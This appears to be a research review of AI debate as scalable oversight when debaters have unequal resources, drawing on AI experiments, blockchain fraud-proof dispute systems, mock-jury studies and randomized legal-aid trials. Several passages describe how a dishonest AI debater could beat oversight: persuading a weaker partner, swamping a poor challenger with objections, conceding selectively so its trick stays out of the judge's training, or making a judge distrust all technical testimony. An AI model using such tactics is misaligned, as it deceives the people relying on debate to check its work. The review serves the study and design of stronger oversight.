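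In the joint search, a weaker adviser that is right may still give up its answer. GPT-4o, the weaker adviser in its pair, abandoned a right answer in about 86% of the moves in which it held one, while Claude did so in about 44%. When the advisers agreed, the GPT-4o-mini judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. A dishonest adviser with more resources would therefore need to persuade only its weaker partner, and the judge would probably accept their answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are generally honest, and acknowledge that both the joint search and debate are vulnerable if one is not.

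Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) consider a different kind of limit in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. In a free-form debate, no rule makes the debaters write out every step or commit to sub-claims. The lack of such rules caused trouble in OpenAI's early debates between people, even though the debaters were equals. It is worse for a weak challenger, because the proofs that such a challenger is protected depend on those rules. The proofs therefore don't apply to most experiments with AI debaters, which have been free-form.

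### Which experiments changed the critic

None of these experiments made the critic weaker in steps while keeping both the proposer and the judge the same.

| Experiment | The critic or second debater | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | Same model as the proposer | Critic and judge together |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Same model as its opponent | Only the judge, in the comparisons above |
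| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Same model as the solver | Judge's strength, critic's word limit and stage of training |
| Jiang and colleagues | A different and unequal model | Procedure, judge and pair of advisers, with nearly the same gap in each pair |

OpenAI tested its code reviewer, the critic in this case, on shrinking budgets, but it counted the bugs the reviewer found and did not measure how a judge ruled after reading the reviews.

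Kenton and colleagues came closest to testing unequal debates when they matched solvers and critics from points in training up to 5% of the run apart. Early on, a critic with more training beat the same solver more often. After about a quarter of the run, extra training no longer gave the critic a consistent advantage. They tested only these small gaps and recorded who won, not whether the judge was right. A critic that wins less often could still help the judge if it loses mostly when the solution is correct.

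## Computer systems that already settle disputes between rich and poor parties

Engineers have designed dispute systems in which, in theory, an honest party can defeat a liar who spends 300,000 times as much. The disputes are about what a computer program outputs, so every step has one exact answer and nobody has to use judgement. In some designs, an honest party can still lose by running out of money, computing power or time.

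### One wrong step among a billion

In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum considered a client with a weak computer who asks several outside servers to run a long program. The client is sure to get the right answer if at least one server is honest, even without knowing which one. The researchers built a working version for Windows programs, and they named the method in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013).

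Suppose two servers run a program of 2³⁰ steps, or about 1.07 billion, and report different results. Both started with the same contents in memory, so there must be a first step after which their memories differ. The client finds it like this:

1. Each server sends a hash of its memory at the halfway point. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, made so that nobody can feasibly find two different sets of data with the same one.
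2. If the hashes match, the first difference is in the second half of the program. If not, it is in the first half.
3. The client repeats this within the disputed half. After 30 halvings only one step is left, and the servers agree on the memory before it but not after it.
4. The client carries out that step and rejects the server that got it wrong.

With 32-byte hashes, the client reads less than two kilobytes during the halvings. The last step uses only a few words of memory, and a server can prove what those words were by sending extra hashes. An honest server has to run the program once, then do roughly the same amount of work again to answer the client's questions, since each question covers half as many steps as the one before.

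Extra compute doesn't help a liar within a single dispute unless the liar has enough to find two sets of data with the same hash. This guarantee is therefore slightly weaker than that of doubly-efficient debate, which holds against unlimited compute.

### How rollups use the same contest

A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers whose owners don't trust one another. Ethereum is a blockchain that can also run programs, but slowly and expensively. A rollup runs the programs elsewhere and posts the results to Ethereum. In an optimistic rollup, Ethereum accepts a posted result unless somebody disputes it within a challenge period, usually about a week. In a dispute, each side puts down a deposit, called a bond, and the two sides repeatedly halve the disputed part of the computation, with Ethereum acting as the client. The loser forfeits its bond.

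The three leading optimistic rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, held over $30 billion in February 2025, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025). Somebody who got a false result accepted might be able to steal all the money in a rollup.

Other rollups attach a cryptographic proof to each result, which removes the need for an opponent. But *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) estimates that proving a computation takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as running it.

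### How an honest party runs out of resources

Rollup developers often say that one honest participant is enough to keep the system safe. *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups* (Capretto, Ceresa and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar promise, but only if that participant can pay the fee for every move. *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) defines "one honest player" as an amount of resources instead of a person. By that definition, a system does not rely on one honest player if it is safe only when honest parties can raise a fixed share of what the attacker spends.

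The usual way to exhaust an honest party is a Sybil attack, in which one attacker pretends to be many participants, each claiming a different false result. If the honest party fights 1,000 of them at once, it may not have enough computers or money. If it fights them one after another and each can stall for a week, the dispute can last 19 years.

BoLD, the system Offchain Labs built for Arbitrum, runs the disputes at the same time. This keeps delays short, but Nehab and colleagues calculate that an attacker with about 6.5 times the honest side's funds could exhaust them and win. They say the honest side in Optimism's system needs at least 51% of what the attacker is willing to lose. The honest side gets its money back if it wins, but must have it available during the dispute. Nehab and colleagues work for Cartesi, which develops competing designs, although some of their figures for BoLD come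 from Offchain Labs.

A party also needs an incentive to check. In *Outsourcing Computation*, Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019) drop the assumption that one server is honest and pay two self-interested servers. If their answers match, each gets a modest fee. If not, a halving dispute follows and the winner gets a much larger payment. If the servers agree to submit the same made-up answer, each can earn more by secretly doing the work and exposing the other. Kong and colleagues prove that honest computation is the only equilibrium, provided the servers can't make a binding agreement to share the money.

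### Making the liars fight one another

In a knockout tournament, an honest party facing 1,000 rivals in a Sybil attack would have to win only ten matches. But an attacker can ruin a simple tournament by entering the correct result under a false name and then losing on purpose.

*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) prevents this by making each participant commit to its entire computation at the start, with one hash covering the memory after every step. Ethereum can then reject any later answer that doesn't fit the commitment. Once a correct computation is entered, nobody can misrepresent it and any honest party can defend it. The honest side's effort during the dispute grows only with the logarithm of the number of rivals, so doubling their number adds one match.

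In a test, one honest machine defeated 300 dishonest ones in a dispute over a program of about 10 billion instructions. The tournament took 128 minutes, with all the machines sharing one large server. The dishonest machines cheated in only three ways, and the test did not include the delays of a real blockchain. Hashing the memory after every instruction would have been too slow, so the team first hashed it about every 17 million instructions, then held smaller tournaments to narrow down each disagreement. These extra stages make the honest side's costs grow somewhat faster than the logarithm.

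The tournament is cheap to defend but slow. An attacker might be able to keep the honest side's messages off Ethereum for up to a week, so a fair match has to allow for a week of silence, and the next match has to allow for it again. Dave, the newer Cartesi design, allows for that week once over the whole dispute. It works as follows:

1. Ethereum sorts the competing results into groups of four, and each one plays a short match against the others in its group.
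2. Any result that loses a match gets a demerit, and the next round groups results with similar numbers of demerits.
3. A result is out after 21 demerits. The attacker must use up eight hours of its week to make the honest side miss a deadline, so it can't do this 21 times without going over the week.

Nehab and colleagues prove that the number of rounds is always less than

13*K* + log_*G* *N* + 2√(*K* log_*G* *N*)

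where *K* is the number of demerits allowed, *G* is the group size and *N* is the number of competing results. With *K* = 21, *G* = 4 and a million results, this is about 312 rounds. Their simulations suggest a much lower maximum of 47 if the attacker blocks no messages. At three matches a round and 0.05 ether (Ethereum's currency) a match, the honest side would spend about 7 ether, plus a refundable bond of 3. The attacker would lose 3 million ether in bonds. If it also used its full week of blocking, the dispute would last 67 rounds and cost the honest side about 10 ether plus the bond.

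Nehab and colleagues compare what an honest party would need against an attacker who spends 3 million ether:

| Design | Bond (ether) | Other costs (ether) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 3 | 7 | 5 weeks |
| Permissionless Refereed Tournaments, single-stage version | 1 | 1 | 22 weeks |
| BoLD, three-level version | 3,600 | 461,539 | 1 week |

A dispute system can protect a poor honest party if everyone else is willing to wait. Dave's delay grows slowly with the number of rivals, and 4,096 times as many would add only about a week.

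### Paying to keep an opponent silent

An attacker can also bribe the people who decide which messages go into each block, the batch of messages that Ethereum adds to its record every 12 seconds. Berger and colleagues, three of whom work at Offchain Labs, model this as a bidding game. In each block, the defender offers a fee to have its next move included. The attacker sees the offer and can pay at least as much to keep the move out. With *T* blocks in the challenge period and *N* moves to make, a defender with budget *D* can guarantee a win against an attacker with budget *A* exactly when

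*A* < *D* × (*T* − *N* + 1) / *N*

The defender's best plan is to offer *D*/*N* in every block. It needs to get through only *N* times, so the attacker has to keep it out of all but *N* − 1 blocks.

A week has about 50,000 blocks, and a BoLD dispute takes about 60 moves. An attacker willing to spend $10 billion, roughly what it could steal from Arbitrum, has $200,000 for each block. The defender needs $200,000 for each move, or $12 million in total, so each of its dollars is worth about 830 of the attacker's. In the contest formula for litigation, by contrast, an extra dollar is worth the same to both sides when their cases are equally strong. If about 2% of the people who build blocks follow the default software instead of taking bribes, the defender needs $5.6 million. Under a proposed change to Ethereum that would let around 20 people add messages to each block, the defender would need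 less than $1 million.

By the same formula, cutting the challenge period from a week to a day would raise the minimum the defender needs from $12 million to about $84 million. If the period stayed at a week but an attacker could force the defender to make 600 moves instead of 60, the defender would need about $121 million. Berger and colleagues leave open what happens when an attacker starts several disputes at once, which BoLD allows in return for a large deposit each time. Their model also omits Ethereum's base fee, which rises quickly when blocks are full and could change the best strategy for both sides.

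### What is in use

BoLD went live on Arbitrum One and its sister system Arbitrum Nova in February 2025, according to The Block's *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD protocol on mainnet for 'permissionless validation'* (2025). The governance proposal, published on Tally, opened disputes to everyone on Arbitrum One but only to approved participants on Nova. Arbitrum's documentation strongly recommends that other systems using BoLD also restrict who can take part, because of the risk of spam and attacks. Restricting participation makes a resource gap less dangerous, but users then have to trust that somebody on the approved list is honest. Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* also describes a two-day period after a dispute in which a Security Council can intervene.

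Cartesi's tournaments are also running on Ethereum. L2BEAT's *Cartesi PRT Honeypot v2* describes the system as an open bounty for anyone who can break the dispute procedure, with a bond of about 0.23 ether. Cartesi (2025) reports that the first version started in June 2025 with a prize of $1,000 in Cartesi's own tokens. A prize that small might attract people looking for programming errors, but it gives nobody a reason to spend millions on wearing down the honest side. The arguments that honest parties can lose for lack of resources, and that the newer designs protect them, therefore rest mainly on calculations and simulations rather than records of real disputes.

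### Disputes about AI models

Arun and colleagues adapted refereed delegation to the training of AI models. Two companies train the same model on the same data, and if their results differ, a referee finds the first training step where they diverged, then the first operation in that step where they diverged. The referee repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. If the companies save 20 checkpoints at each level of the search, they have to repeat less than 6% of the training.

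Honest parties can still disagree, because computers round numbers. Adding the same three numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals, and different chips often use different orders. An honest company could therefore be found to have cheated because it used another brand of chip. Arun and colleagues wrote software that prevents this by fixing the order, but it made training and running a small Llama model take about 60% longer.

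This method can show that a company trained a model as instructed, but not that the model is any good. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) addresses how to choose between two models when checking a single prediction is expensive. In its example, the models predict how proteins interact, and each check requires a laboratory experiment. Two rival advisers report the results on a sample of proteins. If they disagree, the client checks one disputed result itself and then relies on the adviser who was right.

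The client needs only one experiment, but an honest adviser may need many. Suppose the client will accept a model whose error rate is at most 1.1 times the better model's, plus one percentage point. The honest adviser then needs on the order of 100 experiments and has to run both models on about 10,000 proteins. If the client won't accept the extra percentage point, the number of model runs needed by an adviser with no prior knowledge of the models may grow exponentially with the length of the input. An honest adviser who doesn't have the resources for this work can't protect the client.

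### What carries over to AI debate

Some of these defences would work in AI debate. A dishonest debater with plenty of compute could raise more objections than its opponent can answer, as a Sybil attacker does. The rules could limit how many objections are open at once and make both sides commit to their full arguments before the challenges begin. Bribery is less of a concern because the developer controls which messages reach the judge. But a debater could have a similar effect by using up the judge's reading time, so each side needs a reserved share of it.

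A debate decided by a human judge lacks the exact final check that these systems have. In a tournament with 301 participants, the honest side has to win nine matches in a row, and a computer that checks the disputed step correctly will always rule for it. If a human judge picked the honest side 90% of the time in each match, the honest side would win all nine only 39% of the time. A rule like Dave's, which allows some losses, might help, but its proof assumes that the honest side loses only when an attacker blocks its messages.

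Everyone in a rollup dispute also agrees on which program should have run, so the honest party can work out the correct record for itself. No such program exists for deciding whether a pull request is safe, so an honest reviewer has to build an argument, and a dishonest coder can offer an argument with steps that neither side knows how to check.

Bonds would also work differently in AI debate. In a rollup, an honest party with enough resources is sure to win and get its bond back. An honest AI debater before a fallible judge would sometimes lose its bond, whether the developer set it in reward or in speaking turns. A penalty large enough to stop a rich debater from bluffing could therefore keep a poor one from raising a valid objection.

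## Laboratory experiments with people on one-sided and uneven argument

People who hear only one side of a dispute lean towards it even when they know there is another side, and tend to be slightly surer of their judgment than people who have heard both. Judges also make poor use of the fact that one party knows more than the other. An opponent can correct much of the resulting error, but mainly if it can examine the evidence directly. These findings come from mock trials and laboratory games, which lack the exact final checks that protect an honest party in a rollup.

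### Who searches harder, and what the judge then sees

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in a case about a stabbing in a tavern. The only issue was whether the defendant had acted in self-defence. The students had five opportunities to buy facts with points, and each extra fact cost more than the last. They then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

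Half the students were partisans, who expected to earn more if their client won. The others were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and the verdict did not affect their pay. The researchers also controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student found would favour the student's client.

Partisans searched harder than neutral students only when the facts were against them. When both sides were partisan, students with 25% of the facts in their favour bought 27.5 facts on average, and students with 75% bought 17. Both groups reported very little that hurt their client, so the judge would have seen a split of about 36% to 64% instead of the true 25% to 75%. The difference in searching is enough to explain this, because a quarter of 27.5 is 6.9 favourable facts and three-quarters of 17 is 12.8, which gives a split of 35% to 65%.

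The side with fewer facts in its favour will usually be the dishonest one, so a contest between equals can make a lie look stronger than it is. Lind and colleagues also see a benefit in the disadvantaged side's extra searching, which partly corrects for bad luck when the first facts found are unrepresentative.

Everyone in this experiment faced the same prices, but its figures suggest what a smaller budget would do. If the better-supported side could afford only nine facts while its opponent still bought 27.5, it would have 6.8 favourable facts to the opponent's 6.9, and its three-to-one advantage would disappear.

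Unequal commitment had a similar effect to unequal searching. When a partisan faced a neutral student, the facts reaching the judge were roughly ten percentage points more favourable to the partisan's client than the facts the pair had found. To the judge, a balanced case looked like a 60–40 split in the partisan's favour, and a 75–25 case looked like 88–12. A developer who trains a coder to win but tells the reviewer only to be fair might create the same bias.

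Lind and colleagues had only eight or ten students in each condition, and they assembled the pairs afterwards because some students had faced an imaginary opponent. No judge ruled on the facts, so the experiment shows how the evidence changed but not whether the verdicts would have been wrong. It also found no sign that partisans reveal more, since pairs of every kind passed on between 18 and 20 different facts.

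*Information gatekeepers* describes a laboratory experiment in which two sides could buy public information, at different prices, to influence a decision maker. In theory, when information becomes more expensive for one side, that side collects less and its opponent collects more. Participants behaved much as the theory predicts and made mistakes about 15% of the time, more often by collecting too much than too little.

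Arguing for a side can also change what the advocate believes. According to *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review of the psychology of legal conflict, people in an adversarial role read the evidence as more favourable to the side they represent. This may explain why partisans in the 1973 experiment passed on more facts that hurt their own client when they faced another partisan. Lind and colleagues suspect that these students had misread the facts as helpful. If AI debaters behave the same way, a debater assigned a false answer might come to believe it. It would then no longer be arguing insincerely, which Carro and colleagues found to be a handicap.

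### When the party in the wrong is hiding something

In experiments run over several years, Block, Parker and colleagues compared two ways of uncovering a fact that would discredit the party who deserved to lose (*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, 2000). In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled the questioning and the judge stayed silent until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the judge asked the questions and the parties were only witnesses.

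Which procedure did better depended on what the honest party knew:

| Who knew about the damaging fact | Procedure that revealed it more often and led to more accurate decisions |
|---|---|
| Only the party who deserved to lose | Inquisitorial |
| That party, while its opponent had a clue | Adversarial |

A clue probably made such a difference because it gave the honest party something to ask about. A reviewer who knows that some test failed last week can demand to see the test log without knowing which test it was, while a reviewer with no clue has to guess. Giving the weaker debater an index of the files or a list of recent failures might therefore help it almost as much as a larger budget, and would take few resources. If that is impossible, the judge may do better to investigate than to wait for a poorly informed debater to find the right question.

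In many disputes the damaging fact stays hidden. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, used the same experiments to examine how judges decided in such cases. The judges did not draw the inferences from silence that Shin's model relies on, and inquisitorial judges were more accurate than adversarial ones, contrary to Shin's prediction. Adversarial judges were more likely to split the disputed amount equally.

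A judge who splits the difference ignores what they could learn from a known resource gap, much like a judge who tosses a coin in the small evidence model. Such economic models therefore describe what a judge could achieve, and an untrained human judge will probably do worse. A developer could partly correct for this by writing the burden of proof into the rules, so that the judge does not have to work it out.

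### Expert witnesses with and without an opponent

Mock-jury experiments come closer to AI debate, because the jurors hear a specialist whose work they cannot check. Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, presented a robbery trial to 1,716 adults who were eligible for jury service. Some heard no fingerprint evidence, some heard only the prosecution's fingerprint expert, and others also heard one of three kinds of defence expert. CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2025), a summary from the research centre that funded the work, gives the share who voted to convict:

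| What the mock jurors heard | Votes to convict | Share of the prosecution expert's effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| No fingerprint evidence | 24% | |
| Prosecution expert alone | 76% | |
| Plus a defence expert on the general risk of error | 58% | 35% |
| Plus a defence expert who found the print too poor to compare | 38% | 73% |
| Plus a defence expert who found that the print was not the defendant's | 32% | 85% |

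The first defence expert did not need to see the fingerprint, but the other two had to examine it. An opponent without access to the evidence therefore removed about a third of the unopposed expert's influence, while an opponent with access removed about three-quarters or more. Of the results in these experiments, this comes closest to measuring how much an evidence gap weakens a debater. It also shows that general criticism helps when a weak debater can offer nothing else.

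No rebuttal fully undid the effect of the prosecution's expert. Even when one expert said that the print belonged to somebody else, 32% of jurors voted to convict, compared with 24% when nobody mentioned fingerprints. The jurors' fears also mattered. After hearing that the print was too poor to compare, those who worried most about acquitting the guilty put the chance that the defendant committed the robbery at 69%, and the other jurors at about 55%.

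The trial had no right answer, so these votes measure only persuasion. The rebuttal experts might have been just as persuasive if the prosecution's expert had been correct. To test whether opposition makes jurors more discerning, experimenters have to vary the quality of the testimony as well as the presence of an opponent.

One experiment tested the effect of opposing experts using a written trial transcript. The defence called an expert whose research was sound in some versions and flawed in others. The prosecution called no expert, an expert who gave standard testimony, or an expert who criticised the research methods. Jurors who heard a prosecution expert convicted more often, whether the defence expert's research was good or bad. They had become more sceptical of expert testimony in general but were no better at spotting the flawed research. In its 1993 *Daubert* ruling, the US Supreme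 Court had assumed that opposing experts were an effective safeguard against junk science. Levett then ran three more studies of why the safeguard had not worked, reported in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*.

In an AI debate, that kind of general scepticism would help honest and dishonest challengers equally. A challenger that can make a judge distrust all technical testimony does not need to find a real error, and the tactic takes almost no effort. It would most harm an honest claimant whose case depends on the judge trusting a long technical argument.

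### Allowing for an opponent who is missing or weak

A judge who knows that one side's arguments are missing could in principle correct for it. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested whether people do this. They gave 137 students short accounts of six legal cases. Some students read the arguments for both sides and voted as jurors. The rest read either the background facts alone or the facts and one side's arguments, and predicted how many of 20 jurors had favoured the plaintiff.

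The researchers made the correction as easy as they could. They reminded the students at every case that the jurors had read more than they had. The arguments added no new facts, so a reader could have guessed much of the missing side from the background. In a second version, 203 students watched actors deliver the arguments on video. The average predictions for the plaintiff, out of 20 votes, were:

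| Version | Heard only the plaintiff | Heard both sides | Heard only the defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 12.3 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Video | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.7 |

Students leaned towards the side they had heard, and leaned further when they watched a speaker for four minutes than when they read a paragraph or two. The lean was largest when both sides of the case had strong and equally persuasive arguments. A missing opponent therefore distorts judgment most in close cases, where a judge most needs help.

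The students also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. Those who had heard one side gave slightly narrower ranges than those who had heard both (10.4 votes compared with 11.1 in the written version, and 7.9 compared with 8.6 on video). They should have given wider ones, because they did not know what the other side would say. Their predictions were no more accurate, and in some comparisons were less accurate. Brenner and colleagues think that people's confidence depends on how consistent the information is, and a single side's story is more consistent than two conflicting ones. A judge's stated confidence is therefore a poor way to detect that a debate was one-sided.

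In a further experiment, 149 students each read only one side's case, and the researchers asked half of them to rate whether the other side's arguments would be weaker or stronger. This simple question reduced the gap between the predictions of those who had read the plaintiff's case and those who had read the defendant's from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, the students who were asked expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker, so the usual mistake seems to be forgetting the other side more than underrating it. Developers could ask a judge the same question before every verdict.

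People can do better than this when they know exactly how the evidence was selected. In *The Value of and Demand for Diverse News Sources*, Calford and Chakraborty (2022) gave people signals with an obvious bias, and 63% of participants corrected for it fully. The few who made biased reports were divided between correcting too little and correcting too much. Many participants were also willing to pay for sources with opposite biases. A judge can calculate a correction for a known bias, but in the legal cases the judge had to imagine what the missing argument would have been. Similarly, a judge can make an allowance after learning that a coder ran 20 tests and reported the best one, but has much less to go on after learning only that the reviewer had two minutes.

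People may also hold a debater's weakness against the side it represents. Brown University (2011) describes experiments by Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman on what they call the weak evidence effect. People who received weak evidence for a prediction could think it less likely than people who received no evidence did. In one example, the prediction was that hybrid and electric cars would spread, and the evidence was a $250 tax credit for buyers. The experiments did not involve debate, but they suggest that a judge could be more confident in bad code after hearing one weak objection from an honest reviewer than after hearing none. A challenger with few resources may do better to admit that it has checked only part of the work than to pad its case with a minor complaint.

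Warnings seem to protect people from one-sided argument less well than an opponent does. In a mock sexual assault trial with 155 participants, a defence expert who explained the limits of invalid hair evidence led to more not-guilty verdicts, while instructions from the judge had no effect. The students in the legal cases still favoured the side they heard despite repeated reminders, as did the forewarned judges in Michael and colleagues' consultancies.

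## What court records and randomized trials show about unequal lawyers

In studies where chance determined who got a lawyer, or which kind, the lawyer often affected the outcome of the case. Tenants in New York lost far less often with a lawyer, and murder defendants in Philadelphia received far fewer life sentences with one kind of lawyer than with another. But in a Massachusetts trial about unemployment benefits, the offer of a lawyer had no clear effect on who won, and it slowed the cases down. Unlike mock trials, these cases had real stakes, but court records seldom show which side was right.

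### What frequent litigants gain

Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, divided litigants into one-shotters, who rarely go to court, and repeat players, who fight many similar cases. A divorcing spouse or an accident victim is usually a one-shotter, while an insurance company or a prosecutor is a repeat player. Galanter called the essay speculative and treated the two types as ends of a scale. A typical repeat player expects to be back in court, has little at stake in any one case and can afford to think about the long run. Galanter lists nine advantages that such a party has:

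1. It knows what disputes to expect, so it can write the contract and keep the records that will matter later.
2. It builds up expertise, has specialists at hand and spends little on preparing each new case.
3. It gets to know the people who run the court.
4. It has a reputation to protect, which makes its threats and refusals believable in negotiations.
5. It can play the odds and accept a heavy loss in one case for a better average result, while a one-shotter with everything at stake has to play safe.
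6. It can lobby for favourable rules.
7. It can shape the rules through court rulings, by choosing which cases to fight and which to settle.
8. It can tell which rule changes will affect practice and which will exist only on paper.
9. It can pay to make sure that officials apply the rules that favour it.

Galanter shows how familiarity can help a party with the example of a court where creditors went to collect debts from people's wages. To even out the work, the clerk scheduled one or two of the heaviest users each day and came to know them well. An observer saw no other favouritism, but noticed that the clerk was readier to believe the creditor's story because the clerk knew the creditor and not the debtor. Here the official had learned to trust one party, whereas some AI debaters have learned which arguments sway a judge. A developer could prevent this kind of trust in AI debate by hiding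 the debaters' identities from the judge.

A party can shift legal rules in its favour by choosing which cases to fight, even if nobody lies. When American car dealers sued manufacturers under a law requiring good faith, a manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 on lawyers for a case it could have settled for $10,000, because the ruling would guide later cases. It could settle the cases in which the facts favoured the dealer and fight the rest, so the courts saw a series of cases that favoured manufacturers. An AI debater that is allowed to concede could do something similar if the developer trains the judge on past debates. For example, an AI coder that concedes whenever a reviewer is about to expose the trick it uses most keeps that trick out of the judge's training.

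Repeat players are not always rich. People repeatedly arrested for drunkenness know the courts well but have too few resources to benefit, and a wealthy person on trial for the first time is a one-shotter. One-shotters also have an advantage, since they can fight as hard as they like without worrying about the next case.

### Experienced advocates

Early figures fit Galanter's argument but do not prove it. He cites a sample of 7,900 civil cases from three cities, in which business and government plaintiffs won more often and lost less often than individual plaintiffs, but the businesses and government bodies may have brought stronger cases.

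The same problem affects evidence from the US Supreme Court, where the Solicitor General's office represents the federal government. According to figures Galanter quotes, the office appealed only about a tenth of the defeats it could have, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. It won about 70% of its appeals, but appellants of all kinds won about two-thirds, so careful selection seems to have added little. The government stood out more when the other side appealed, winning 56% of those cases between 1964 and 1966, compared with about a third for a typical party in that position. The office's skill and its credibility with the justices may explain this, but so may the government's agreement with the Court on legal doctrine.

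Haire, Lindquist and Hartley, in *Attorney Expertise, Litigant Success, and Judicial Decisionmaking*, distinguish a lawyer's experience before a US appeals court from specialist knowledge of the subject. They point out that a lawyer needs both to judge whether an appeal is worth bringing. An experienced lawyer may therefore win often partly because they turn down hopeless appeals. Tippett (2022), in *Does Lawyering Matter?*, reports that earlier research linked experience and good working relationships in a particular court to better results, but such a correlation could come from advocacy, case selection or both.

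Random assignment of cases deals with that difficulty. A public defender's office in Nevada assigned cases to its lawyers at random, and David Abrams and Albert Yoon found that each extra year of experience was associated with a 1.7% shorter sentence. At that rate, a lawyer with ten years' experience would obtain sentences about 17% shorter than a beginner. Lawyers who stay for ten years may also differ from beginners in other ways.

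### Tenants who got a lawyer by chance

In the early 1990s, by one estimate, 98% of landlords in New York's Housing Court had a lawyer, compared with 12% of tenants. *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues, 2001) tested the effect of providing lawyers to more tenants. Researchers approached low-income tenants queuing at the Manhattan court to answer claims for unpaid rent. A legal aid lawyer checked that each tenant was eligible and could benefit from help, then opened a numbered envelope that determined whether the tenant would get a lawyer. The study followed 134 tenants in each group, and the judges did not know which cases the study included.

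The court ruled against 32% of the tenants whose envelope promised a lawyer and 52% of the others. That 20-point difference understates the effect of having a lawyer, because only 56% of the first group got one, while 4% of the second group found one elsewhere. Dividing the 20 points by the difference in representation gives a reduction of about 38 points for tenants who had a lawyer because of the draw. This estimate may be somewhat too high, since some tenants in the first group may have received advice or a paralegal's help instead.

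Some of the benefit came from fewer defaults. About 28% of the tenants in the second group defaulted or failed to appear, compared with 16% in the first. Even if every default led to a judgment, this difference would explain only 12 of the 20 points. According to the legal aid staff, the lawyers also worked out how much rent the tenants really owed, negotiated time to pay, pressed the welfare agency for money and won rent reductions where landlords had neglected repairs.

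Most of these lawyers were volunteers from corporate firms who handled only one or two cases, with close support from legal aid specialists. A newcomer can evidently do well against a repeat player with help from someone who knows the court. In AI debate, a developer could similarly give a weak debater advice from a model that has studied the judge.

The legal aid lawyers in the trial chose tenants they expected to benefit, which probably made the effect larger than it would be for tenants in general. But the court assigned the cases to judges known for helping people without lawyers, which probably made it smaller.

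Full representation also seems to work better than partial help, at least in some courts. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2013), in *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance*, studied tenants facing eviction in a Massachusetts District Court. A random draw decided which tenants were offered a lawyer for the whole case and which were offered only limited help. About two-thirds of the tenants offered a lawyer for the whole case kept their homes, compared with one-third of the others. The trial had only 129 cases, according to J-PAL's *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance in a District Court*, but chance would rarely produce a difference this large.

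In a companion trial in a Massachusetts Housing Court, Greiner and colleagues found no statistically significant benefit from the full offer. The comparison was again with another form of legal help, so the result does not show that lawyers made no difference. In their slides, Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy point to differences in how the two programmes found and screened tenants, and in whether their lawyers confronted landlords or brokered deals. The programmes differed in so many ways that the trials cannot show which difference mattered.

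### When an offer of a lawyer made little difference

Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, tested a well-regarded service run by Harvard law students. It represented people in disputes over unemployment benefits, at hearings where a judge considered the claim afresh. Of 207 claimants, 78 were offered representation and 129 were not. Those with an offer won 76% of the time, and the others won 72%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −6 to +16 percentage points, so a moderate benefit remains possible. Statistical modelling narrowed the interval to between −6 and +9 points.

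The offer did delay decisions. Cases with an offer took about 53 days from the first interview to the decision, compared with 37 days for cases without one. The delay matters to claimants whom the agency has wrongly refused, because they get no money until the judge corrects the mistake.

The procedure may explain why the offer made so little difference. Before the hearing, an official had already gathered the documents and questioned both sides. At the hearing, the judge questioned each witness first and then let the parties add questions. Some judges avoided reading the lawyers' written arguments until they had drafted a decision, because they feared confusing argument with evidence. Greiner and Pattanayak also suggest that the issues may have been simple, or that the people who sought help may have been unusually capable. The procedural explanation fits Block, Parker and colleagues' laboratory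 finding that judges who ask the questions do better when one party has no clue. A weak AI judge may not be able to question the parties well enough, as Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' experiment suggests.

### Two kinds of defence lawyer in Philadelphia

In Philadelphia, court staff assigned every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer to the public defender's office, and judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. Anderson and Heaton, in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (2012), used this rule to compare the two kinds of lawyer across 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005. Everybody had a lawyer, so the study measures a difference in the quality of the defence. This makes it a closer parallel to an AI debate between a strong and a weak debater than a study that compares people who have lawyers with people who don't.

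Many defendants changed lawyers early on, for example because the public defender had a conflict of interest. Anderson and Heaton therefore compared the groups by first assignment and scaled up the difference, much like the calculation for the New York tenants. For instance, 26.2% of defendants first assigned to appointed lawyers received life sentences, compared with 19.5% of those first assigned to the public defender. The two groups differed by 44 percentage points in how many actually had a public defender, so the 6.7-point gap becomes about 15 points. These are the estimates after adjusting for the defendants' characteristics:

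| Outcome | Average for those first assigned appointed lawyers | Estimated change with a public defender |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | −3.7 points, not significant |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | −11.0 points |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | −16.1 points |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | −2.6 years |

The effect on life sentences is the best supported, because it was also large when Anderson and Heaton compared defendants in the same case, who faced the same witnesses and police investigation. The effect on murder convictions is less certain, because without the adjustments it shrinks to 5 points and could be due to chance.

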